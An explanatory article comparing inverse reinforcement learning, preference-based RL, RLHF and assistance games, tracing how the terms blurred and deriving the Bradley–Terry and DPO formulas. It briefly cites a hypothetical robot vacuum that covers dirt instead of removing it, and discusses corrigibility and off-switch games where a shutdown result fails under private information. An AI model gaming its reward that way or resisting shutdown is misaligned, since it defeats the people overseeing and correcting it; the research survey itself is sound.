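# Inverse reinforcement learning, preference-based reinforcement learning and assistance games: how the terms have blurred and what that changes

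## What are inverse reinforcement learning, preference-based reinforcement learning and assistance games?

Inverse reinforcement learning, preference-based reinforcement learning and assistance games are frameworks for building machines that get their goals from a person instead of from a formula an engineer wrote in advance. In each, the person knows at least roughly what a good outcome looks like, and the machine has to learn it. The frameworks differ in how the machine learns this and whether it keeps learning once it has started work.

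All three build on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally an engineer writes the rule that sets the reward, but bad rules are easy to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when all the dirt is gone. The robot detects dirt only through a camera, so it may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. Learning the goal from people is meant to avoid writing such rules by hand.

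Researchers and commentators often use the terms "inverse reinforcement learning", "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "assistance games" interchangeably. Do the terms refer to one problem or several, and what changes if people mix them up? In particular, does treating a model of human judgments as if it were an assistance game distort the debate about corrigibility (an AI system's acceptance of correction or shutdown) and about systems that are uncertain of their goals?

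### One kitchen, two dishes

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a kitchen example that can illustrate all the frameworks. A cook wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. A robot helps her, but it does not know which dish she wants, and she cannot tell it directly. At each step, the cook and the robot can each prepare one unit of one ingredient or do nothing. The reward is 1 if they make the dish she wants and 0 otherwise. Preventing her from telling the robot is artificial in a kitchen, but it represents the real difficulty people have in specifying what they want.

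The robot is the agent, or decision-maker. The state is the situation it faces, here the ingredients already on the counter, and its actions are the things it can do next. A reward function assigns a number to outcomes or actions, which defines what the agent should maximize. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. In the standard problem, as Murphy (2024) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which is the total reward over all steps, averaged over what might happen by chance.

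A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces with a rule for how actions change the state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If somebody tells the robot to make a sandwich by itself, the kitchen is a simple MDP in which the robot uses two units of bread and one of meat, then stops.

With the order unknown, the kitchen becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Here the robot cannot see which dish the cook has in mind, so it holds a belief, a probability for each dish, and revises it as it sees more. Suppose it starts at even odds and the cook picks at random among the units her dish needs. Two of the sandwich's three units are bread, compared with one of the soup's four. If she reaches for bread, the probability of a sandwich rises from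 one half to 8/11, or about 73%. If she reaches for tomatoes, it drops to zero.

The robot can start helping while it is still learning which dish the cook wants. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the robot first prepares meat, which both dishes need. If the cook has meanwhile prepared bread, the robot prepares a second slice, and if she has prepared tomatoes, it prepares more tomatoes.

### The robot watches

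Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. For example, a robot using IRL might watch a cook make dinner. If she makes soup every night even though she has bread for sandwiches, a reward function that ranks soup above sandwiches would explain her choice. Many other reward functions would explain it too, which is a separate problem.

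Few cooks are optimal, so many versions of IRL assume that the cook is Boltzmann-rational. She chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliably she chooses better options. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the best option approaches 1.

IRL outputs a reward function, so to make dinner the robot still has to find a policy that scores well on it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn against having the robot adopt a person's reward as its own. People's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee, and a robot that learns this should bring them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

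Malik and colleagues point out that standard IRL implicitly assumes that the robot only watches and that the cook works as though it were not there. She does not hold up the tomatoes so that it can see them, or slow down at the tricky part. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add the more practical objection that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. A tired cook who skips washing the lettuce may still want the robot to wash it.

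### The robot asks which is better

In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), a person compares the robot's attempts at a task. For example, the robot makes soup twice, and the cook watches a clip of each attempt and says which she prefers. Wirth and colleagues define the field by its use of relative judgments instead of a numerical reward. They also allow for mistakes by the judge, who might give a different verdict on the same pair of clips another day.

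Algorithms differ in what they learn from her verdicts. An algorithm can learn a policy directly, for instance by keeping a set of candidate policies, showing her clips from two of them at a time, and favouring the ones that win more often. It can learn a preference model, which predicts which of two next actions she would favour given what is on the counter, and then take the action that wins the most predicted comparisons. Or it can learn what Wirth and colleagues call a utility function, which scores a whole attempt, and optimize that score much as ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes a reward. Only the utility function resembles a reward function, so PbRL need not learn a reward at all. This is easy to overlook because the best-known recent systems do learn one.

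Whole clips are easy for the cook to judge but harder for the robot to learn from. If she prefers the attempt with the thicker soup, the robot still has to work out whether the extra tomatoes or a longer simmer was responsible. She could compare single actions instead ("bread now, or meat?"), but then she has to foresee what each would lead to.

PbRL differs from IRL most concretely in who produces the behaviour. In IRL the cook produces it, and the robot cannot try something new and find out what she thinks of it. In PbRL the algorithm generates behaviour for her to judge. This can include cooking better than her own, because someone who cannot poach an egg can usually still tell a good one from a bad one.

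### The robot practises against a model of her judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of this idea that most people have met, because developers use it to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) gives the usual steps. Developers first train a language model on examples. They then fit a reward model to people's comparisons or rankings of responses, and use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly. Fitting a reward model and using its output as the reward is called reward modeling.

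The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an option with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

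In the kitchen, the cook might compare a few hundred pairs of clips. The developers fit a reward model to her answers, and the robot then practises on thousands of attempts that the model scores and she never sees. Kaufmann and colleagues count this as a main attraction of the approach, since attempts without a human label can still improve the policy. But for most of its practice, the robot is trained to satisfy a model of the cook rather than the cook herself.

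Kaufmann and colleagues use RLHF for a wide family of methods that includes learning from corrections, advice and comments in plain language, with PbRL as one member. Some RLHF methods don't use a reward model, including one proposed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. Reinforcement learning of language models also doesn't always involve human feedback. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model, Mellum 2, for which no reward model was trained, since a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training data. This approach falls outside all the frameworks here because it doesn't learn anyone's preferences.

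### The robot and the cook work together

In an assistance game, the robot and the cook work together from the first step. Both are rewarded when the dish she wanted comes out right, but only she knows which dish that is. The robot always aims to do well under her reward function, and it updates its belief about that function each time she acts. The best-known formal version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) treats "assistance game" as a later name for CIRL.

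If the cook ignores the robot, this is the POMDP above, because she is then part of the environment. It becomes a game when she takes the robot into account. Her actions then put food on the counter and also give the robot information, and she may choose them partly to inform it.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference this makes in a second kitchen, where the choice is between soup and salad and only the salad contains spinach. The cook wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot that interprets her as if it already knew her goal, and she had nothing to convey, fails to work out that she wants soup. A robot that expects her to be informative reasons from the same wait that someone who wanted salad would have reached for the spinach, so it switches to soup.

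The robot can also ask the user what they want. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build an assistance game for language-model assistants and test it on household tasks, among others. Their assistant keeps a short list of guesses about what the user means, written in ordinary language, with a weight on each, and updates the list during the conversation. Before it acts, it estimates how much the answer to a question would help, subtracts a penalty for bothering the user, and asks only if the result is positive. In the first kitchen, a question at the start would help little, since the robot can prepare meat whichever dish the cook wants.

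Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that solving an assistance game, unlike RLHF, requires a model of how a person will respond to the assistant's actions. The robot understood the cook's pause because its model of why people pause was right. If the model is poor, the assistant may do badly with real people.

### The frameworks side by side

The table gives the standard case of each framework. "Acting" means working for the person, so a robot that makes clips for the cook to judge is still in training. The last column concerns run-time goal uncertainty, which means that the acting system itself holds a belief over possible goals and updates it while it acts.

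| Framework | What the human supplies | Assumption about the human | What the method outputs | Does learning stop before acting begins? | Does the acting system hold a belief about the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Demonstrations of the task | She acts optimally or nearly so, as if no machine were learning from her | A reward function, which a further step turns into a policy | Usually yes | Usually no; it optimizes one inferred reward |
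| Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) | Judgments that one behaviour is better than another | Her judgments reflect what she wants, with some errors | A policy, with or without a learned reward | Usually yes, though judging and practice alternate during training | Not by design |
| RLHF with a reward model | For language models, mostly comparisons of responses | She prefers the higher-scoring response more often, the more so the larger the gap | A reward model, then a policy that scores well on it | Usually yes | Not by design |
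| Assistance game | Her actions in the shared task, which can include answers and corrections | She knows the goal, and the machine has a usable model of how she acts on it | A policy for the machine that responds to what she has done so far | No | Yes |

Some of these entries have exceptions. An IRL algorithm can return a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, and a robot could in principle keep revising that distribution while it works in the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a game can consist of a learning phase followed by a phase in which the robot works alone, so the "no" in the bottom row applies in general but not always.

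RLHF is marked "not by design" in the table because nothing in the method requires the assistant to keep track of its uncertainty about what the user wants. Researchers do study uncertainty about the reward in RLHF, and it is the subject of *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). One approach is to train several reward models and penalize responses on which the reward is uncertain. But this uncertainty is used during training, and it does not by itself give the finished assistant a set of probabilities over what the present user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF works against tracking this uncertainty, because an assistant that earns its reward for one highly rated response has little reason to ask a clarifying question. Their claim is about incentives, and a chatbot trained with RLHF can still ask what its user meant.

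The assumption that the human knows the goal may also be wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot helping a person who is still learning her own reward function from the rewards she receives. Her early choices are poor evidence of what she will turn out to like, so a robot that assumes they reflect her true preferences can learn the wrong reward function.

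Two common terms don't have their own rows in the table because each covers several methods. "Reward learning" is any approach that first learns a reward from human input and then optimizes it. Reward modeling is its deep-learning form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use "reward learning" for learning from demonstrations and comparisons, and also from someone pushing a robot away or turning it off. "Value learning" is a looser term for almost any method by which a machine learns what people care about, including assistance games. The claim that value learning keeps a machine uncertain about its goal is true of the bottom row of the table, but generally not of the three rows above it.

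## Where did the names come from, and how have their meanings shifted?

Control engineers, roboticists and machine-learning researchers coined these terms over about sixty years for the specific problems they were working on. Later authors applied them to related problems. The terms are confusing today partly because some have changed meaning, and partly because separate groups gave different names to much the same thing.

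### Working backwards from behaviour

The oldest version of the idea is inverse optimal control. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a control law, the engineers' term for a policy, and asked which performance indices would make it optimal. A performance index corresponds to a reward function, although engineers usually minimize it. Kalman answered the question completely for a narrow class of linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Boyd and colleagues characterized the general linear-quadratic case in 1994.

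Engineers had a practical reason to work backwards, since working forwards requires a performance index and a good one is hard to write. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, described designers trying one index after another until the resulting system looked good. The real criterion was the designers' own judgment, and they adjusted the index to satisfy it. People now make much the same complaint about hand-written reward functions.

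Obermayer and Muckler also applied the method to people. Engineers already suspected that a trained operator steering a vehicle or tracking a target was optimizing something, but they could not say what. Obermayer and Muckler took published mathematical models of human operators and calculated which performance index each would optimize. The results were inconclusive. Some models did not fit the theory well, but some trends were consistent with an operator who optimizes. They also noticed that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some index, so they had to rule out indices that no engineer would accept. By 1965, researchers were already trying to infer a person's objective from behaviour, and they knew that behaviour alone leaves too many possible objectives.

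More than thirty years later, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the question into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. Nobody can inspect the reward functions of people and animals directly. For example, an observer may know that someone cares about both speed and cost without knowing how she weighs them.

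Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then stated the problem for Markov decision processes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They thought a machine could use this to learn a skill from an expert, or a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is optimizing. They met the 1965 difficulty in a new form, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. They therefore preferred a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

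### Why "inverse reinforcement learning" is a slight misnomer

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without knowing how the world will respond to its actions, and learns this by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in its standard form, assumes that the observer already knows how the world works and is missing only the reward. Finding good behaviour in a known world is called planning, or optimal control. IRL reverses that calculation by inferring the reward from observed behaviour.

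In *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), Bagnell gives this as a reason to prefer the older name and calls the newer one "somewhat misleading". Another reason is that the older name connects the work to Kalman's. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), made a similar point in a June 2021 podcast interview with Filan, mentioning a joke among researchers that IRL is "a slight misnomer".

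A true inverse of reinforcement learning would start from a record of somebody learning. Chan and colleagues' work on the assistive bandit comes closer to this than most IRL does, because their robot must infer the reward from the choices of a person who is still learning what she likes.

The name "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) is a misnomer, but it does little harm unless a reader concludes from it that IRL must involve trial and error. Many authors use both this name and "inverse optimal control", and Lazarski and Fisac (2026) treat the two as synonyms.

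### When the policy became the aim

Ng and Russell (2000) aimed to recover the expert's reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can find a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by that unknown function, even if it never recovers the function.

This sounds paradoxical, but the algebra is short. Suppose the reward in a state s is a weighted sum of features:

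R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features and w lists the weights. The expected total reward of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected total of each feature over time, with later steps counting for less. If the learner's feature totals match the expert's, the two policies earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are.

Suppose a cook cares about minutes spent and food wasted, in some unknown proportion. On average she takes thirty minutes and wastes one tomato. A robot with the same averages does exactly as well as she does, however much she cares about waste. To match the expert's feature totals, the algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy it has produced so far. It uses those weights only to train the next policy, then compares the feature totals again and repeats until they nearly match.

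The result made having many candidate rewards much less of a problem for anyone who just wanted a competent robot. It didn't help scientists who wanted to know what an animal was optimizing. It also doesn't settle what the robot should do in a different kitchen, where the cook could save ten minutes by wasting a second tomato, because that choice depends on the reward weights.

After 2004, "IRL" could mean recovering a reward as the goal or as a step towards imitating someone. A researcher who reports that IRL worked may therefore mean that it found the right reward or that the robot behaved well. Hadfield-Menell used the second sense in the interview with Filan, calling IRL "basically a type of imitation learning". That description fits apprenticeship learning, but not the other use Ng and Russell had in mind.

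### From preferences to feedback

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) has a separate origin. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, early methods for learning from human feedback had people score an agent's actions, advise it or criticize it. Researchers disagreed about how to interpret the scores. TAMER, a method from 2009, treats a score as an estimate of how good an action is in the long run. A later method, COACH, treats it as a judgment of the action relative to the agent's current behavior, so a trainer can praise an action when a beginner agent takes it but not when an expert agent does.

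In 2011, Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), which replaced numerical rewards with comparisons. The name described the kind of data a person supplied but didn't specify what the algorithm would learn from that data, and the 2017 survey by Wirth et al. included methods with and without a learned reward.

The best-known paper in this line is by Christiano and colleagues (2017), who learned a reward from comparisons and optimized it with deep reinforcement learning. They called their setting PbRL, but later authors cite the paper as a founding work of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name that Kaufmann and colleagues trace to papers from 2021 and 2022. In 2018, Leike and colleagues put "reward modeling" in the title of a research agenda, naming the approach after the component that predicts human judgments.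 Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that early papers also used "reinforcement learning from human preferences".

At first, "RLHF" referred to the same thing as "PbRL", namely learning behaviour from relative judgments. The two terms have since separated in at least two incompatible ways:

- Some authors separate them by method. Jeon and colleagues (2020) describe PbRL as learning a policy directly from preferences, without a reward, while people often associate RLHF with reward models and deep learning.
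- Others separate them by data. For Kaufmann and colleagues, PbRL covers only relative judgments and is one part of the wider family of RLHF.

PbRL therefore learns a reward function as Christiano and colleagues use the term, but not as Jeon and colleagues use it. Kaufmann and colleagues present their division as an interpretation of how most people now use the words, and acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted.

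In 2016 Christiano proposed a third name, "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", for training an agent that receives feedback on only some of its experience. The term did not catch on, and few recent papers use it, although it is a fairly good description of a robot practising against a reward model.

The word "preference" is used in two senses. In PbRL, a preference is a judgment between options, such as "the second soup is better". Russell uses the word more broadly. Rohin Shah, summarizing Russell's book *Human Compatible* in the *Alignment Newsletter*, quotes three principles for designing machines: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate evidence about them is human behaviour. Here "preferences" means everything a person wants, roughly the hidden reward function, and comparisons are just one kind of evidence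 about it. So "learning from human preferences" and "learning human preferences" can describe quite different projects. A system trained on a million comparisons may still not have learned the person's preferences in Russell's sense.

The histories of IRL and RLHF also stayed separate. Lambert observes that the RLHF literature rarely mentions IRL, even though inferring a reward from behaviour is closely related to fitting a reward model. He attributes this separation to the engineering work that made RLHF reliable.

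### Did "assistance game" replace "CIRL"?

The word "assistance" is older than CIRL. Fern and colleagues (2014) developed a decision-theoretic model of assistance, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) regard that model as a special case of CIRL in which the hidden parameter stands for a particular goal state. But Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the machine's environment, while CIRL treats her as a second decision-maker with a reason to teach the machine.

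Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered CIRL as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine's objectives to match those of the people around it. They named it as a kind of IRL, although one of their main points was that IRL's assumption about the person rules out much useful teaching.

Authors disagree about how the name changed next. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, say that recent work renamed CIRL "assistance games" to avoid confusion with the game-theory meaning of "cooperative". Game theorists usually call a game cooperative if its players can make binding agreements, whereas in CIRL the word means that both players receive the same reward. Freedman and Gleave keep the older name because readers of the forum where they posted were used to it.

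In a newsletter, Rohin Shah also writes of a game "originally called a CIRL game but now called an assistance game", without giving a reason for the change. But elsewhere the newsletter calls CIRL a formal model of an assistance game, which suggests that assistance games are the broader category. Lazarski and Fisac say that researchers first introduced assistance games under the name CIRL. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) write that the assistance games framework is "also known as" CIRL.

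Hadfield-Menell disagrees. When Filan asked whether CIRL was the same thing as an assistance game, Hadfield-Menell called it a subclass and "the simplest base case". *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral thesis, uses almost the same words. It also refers to "cooperative assistance games", an odd phrase if the new name was meant to drop "cooperative". Freedman and Gleave may well be right about why some authors switched, but their explanation can't cover everyone.

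*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) also treats assistance games as the larger category. It describes them as generalizing CIRL to partial observability, where the players may not see everything relevant to the situation.

The 2016 definition is precise enough to test these accounts against. It has one human and one robot, who both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Their shared reward depends on a fixed parameter, which the human learns at the start and the robot has to infer. The table compares this definition with three later models that their authors call assistance games.

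| | CIRL as defined in 2016 | Lazarski and Fisac | Garber and colleagues | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's goal | Fixed for the whole game | Fixed for the whole game | Fixed, since there is only one decision to make | Can change every round |
| What the person can see | Her goal and the state of the world | Her goal and the state of the world | Only part of the situation | Her goal for the current round |
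| What the machine can see | The state of the world and her actions | The state of the world and her actions | Its own part of the situation, which she may not see | Her actions, and the reward after each round |

Lazarski and Fisac's game, in which the human and the robot take turns placing blocks, closely fits the 2016 definition of CIRL. Turn-taking is compatible with that definition, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves describe turn-based CIRL games. For this game, "assistance game" is just a newer name for CIRL.

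The game of Garber and colleagues is not a CIRL game, because the assistant can have private information of a kind that CIRL does not allow the robot to have. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its code will work on, but neither knows both.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) call the two frameworks the same but study a game that departs from the 2016 definition of CIRL. In their game, the person's goal can change from round to round and the assistant sees how much reward each round produced, whereas the robot in CIRL has to choose using only the history of states and actions. Packing the whole sequence of goals into a single fixed parameter would not make the games equivalent, because the CIRL human observes the parameter at the start and would know all her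 future goals in advance. In their game, she sees each goal only when its round arrives.

Treating CIRL as a subclass of assistance games therefore fits the 2016 definition best. Accounts of a renaming are reasonable as history, since many authors did start calling the original game an assistance game, but those authors then also used the new name for games that the original definition excludes. The distinction matters because a theorem about CIRL need not hold for assistance games in general. Garber and colleagues show that a well-known result about switching off a machine can fail once the machine has private information.

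Hadfield-Menell uses the term more broadly still, and in the interview with Filan described people's relationship with future AI systems as an assistance game that is "not actually cooperative IRL", because it involves many people, changing rewards and much hidden information. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, proposes that machines should keep receiving information about people's goals while they work, through questions, feedback or observation. CIRL is one formal model of this proposal, though outsiders often take it to be the centre's whole agenda.

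If "assistance game" is defined too broadly, it could cover even an ordinary machine with a fixed objective, treated as a game in which all the information about the goal arrives at the start. Reward modeling would then count too, and readers could no longer tell from the term whether a system keeps learning what people want after it starts to act.

### What researchers expected from each approach

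The vocabulary changed as researchers changed their minds about what would work. In the early and middle 2010s, some people concerned about advanced AI had a rough plan to apply IRL to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet. They would infer a reward function that represented human values, then train an AI to maximize it. The most impressive AI systems of the time were game players such as AlphaGo, which contained no model of what people wanted, so it seemed natural to extract human values separately and supply them to the AI.

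Even then, researchers knew this plan was naive, because people are not fully rational and the same behaviour can reflect a preference, a bias or both. If someone eats a whole packet of biscuits, an algorithm could infer either that she wanted them all or that she has poor self-control. CIRL addressed a different weakness. It replaced the fixed record of behaviour with a person who takes part, and it aimed for a helpful policy instead of a correct reward function.

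Chan and colleagues began their work in 2017 with a general framework they called "cooperative reinforcement learning", a name that also fell out of use. They wanted to drop CIRL's assumption that the human knows her own reward. A CIRL robot can track a probability for each possible reward function. In the new setting, it also had to consider what the human might currently believe about her own reward, which made the space of possibilities far larger. Standard solvers scaled badly, so the researchers trained a neural network by trial and error in simulation. They eventually narrowed the project to bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs.

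By 2022, developers had settled on RLHF with a reward model instead. Its outline is closer to the old IRL plan than to CIRL, since it first learns a reward and then maximizes it. The main changes from that plan were that comparisons replaced recorded behaviour, and that language models trained on the internet could predict human judgments far better than AlphaGo could. Unlike in CIRL, no human acted alongside the system on a shared task, and the method did not explicitly represent uncertainty about what people wanted.

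Research on assistance games has continued, and some of it helps explain why developers chose the simpler route. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for their repeated game. Over many rounds, these algorithms earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

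## Are inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based reinforcement learning the same problem?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) have separate histories, but when PbRL learns a reward, the two usually share a formula. It assumes that a person is more likely to choose better options, and an algorithm looks for the reward function that makes her actual choices most likely. This is a good reason to treat them as one statistical problem, but their data aren't interchangeable. Interpreting demonstrations requires different knowledge of the person's situation than interpreting comparisons does, and even unlimited data of each kind would leave different aspects of her reward function undetermined.

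### A comparison is a choice between two options

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational cook demonstrates one way of making dinner, ξ, out of a set C of ways she could have made it. If r(ξ) is the total reward of ξ, the probability that she demonstrates it is

P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every ξ′ in C, and β sets how reliably she chooses well. Now let the robot show her clips of just two attempts, A and B, and ask which she prefers. C has two members, so the sum has two terms:

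P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

The function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid of z. Setting β = 1, which only fixes the units of reward, gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

For example, let soup be worth 2, a sandwich 1 and burnt toast 0, with β = 1. A cook who can make any of the three makes soup 67% of the time, a sandwich 24% and toast 9%. If she compares only soup and a sandwich, she picks soup 73% of the time. The odds of soup over a sandwich are about 2.7 to 1 in both cases.

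Economists used this model first. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces a line from McFadden's work on choice in the 1970s, through Rust's extension to sequences of choices, to IRL and the methods that now train language models. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes that economists and machine-learning researchers have been studying "exactly the same probabilistic model under different names". The two fields explain the randomness differently, though. In the economists' version, set out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the cook makes no mistakes but has passing reasons that the observer can't see. If those reasons follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, her choices follow the exponential rule.

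The derivation's one weak spot is that it treats the cook as choosing a whole course of events, when she chooses only her actions and chance may decide whether the soup boils over. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a 2008 form of IRL built on whole courses of events is biased towards risk when outcomes are partly random. A 2010 version fixed this by applying the randomness only to the person's own choices. The two versions agree when chance plays no part in outcomes, and the reduction from whole demonstrations to comparisons is exact only in that case.

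### Pushes, words and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to almost anything a person does around a robot, under the name "reward-rational implicit choice". The extended formula requires the set of options the person chose from and a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The set is "implicit" if nobody listed the options for her. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour and can't directly score a shove or a sentence. The probability that she chooses option c is then proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))), or to the exponential of β times the average reward if c could stand for several behaviours.

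A shutdown command can be treated as a preference comparison. When a robot is carrying a pan across the kitchen, the cook can switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off stands for what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for letting it finish its plan. The probability that she switches it off is sigmoid(β(r(stop) − r(continue))), so a shutdown is a Bradley–Terry comparison between a trajectory that stops early and a continuation that is never observed. If the reward for stopping is higher by 3 and β = 1, she presses the switch about 95% of the time. The robot can therefore infer from being switched off that its plan was probably worse than stopping.

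Other signals are harder to translate. When someone pushes a robot arm, the options are all the pushes she could have given, and ψ spreads the chosen one smoothly over the rest of the arm's path. The instruction "avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that stay off the rug. Praise means that the robot did at least as well as the person expected, and punishment means that it did worse. Even an untrodden carpet is evidence, since people must have walked around it. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the type of feedback is itself a choice, so a cook who hits the off switch when she could have said "left a bit" conveys information by choosing that signal.

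The best argument for merging the two problems is that a robot can combine every signal in one belief, because all the signals concern the same reward function. Jeon and colleagues merge the methods, but they call this reward learning and keep "IRL" for learning from demonstrations. They also warn that a designer may guess the implicit options wrongly and so infer the wrong reward. The basic formula describes someone who chooses what is best, but the human in an assistance game may instead act in order to teach.

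### Is RLHF a form of IRL?

A tutorial given at two conferences in 2025 goes further and classes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a form of IRL. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the old text with that token added. These transitions are known and deterministic. Only the reward is missing, which is the starting point of IRL. Since RLHF supplies the reward by inferring people's objectives from their feedback, they conclude that it "can be viewed" as an IRL method.

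But their own overview of problem settings lists IRL and PbRL separately and puts RLHF under PbRL. They also describe IRL as learning a reward that, when maximized, would reproduce the behaviour in the data. Developers want a reward model to help the language model write better responses than the ones people compared, not reproduce them.

Rawat takes the opposite view, that RLHF is "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense". The aim of RLHF is to learn a reward from judgments and then solve the resulting decision problem, rather than to explain observed behaviour.

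Whether inverse and preference-based reinforcement learning are the same problem depends on whether judging counts as behaviour. Fitting a reward model means inferring a reward from people's choices, so half of RLHF is an inverse problem. But the inferred reward explains how people judged text rather than how anyone wrote it. Calling RLHF "IRL" is defensible if judging counts as behaviour, but it could lead a reader to assume that the reward came from expert demonstrations. RLHF does use demonstrations in its first step, but only for the model to imitate.

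### Direct preference optimization

If the shared choice model is what matters, a separate reward model should be optional. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that it is. In the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, developers usually penalize the language model for drifting from a reference model, typically the one they started with. Let λ be the weight of the penalty, x a prompt and y a response. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

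π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels:

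P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(λ log(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − λ log(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x))).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model until this formula makes people's recorded preferences as probable as possible. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding short dialogues. Sun and van der Schaar cite later studies in which carefully tuned RLHF did better.

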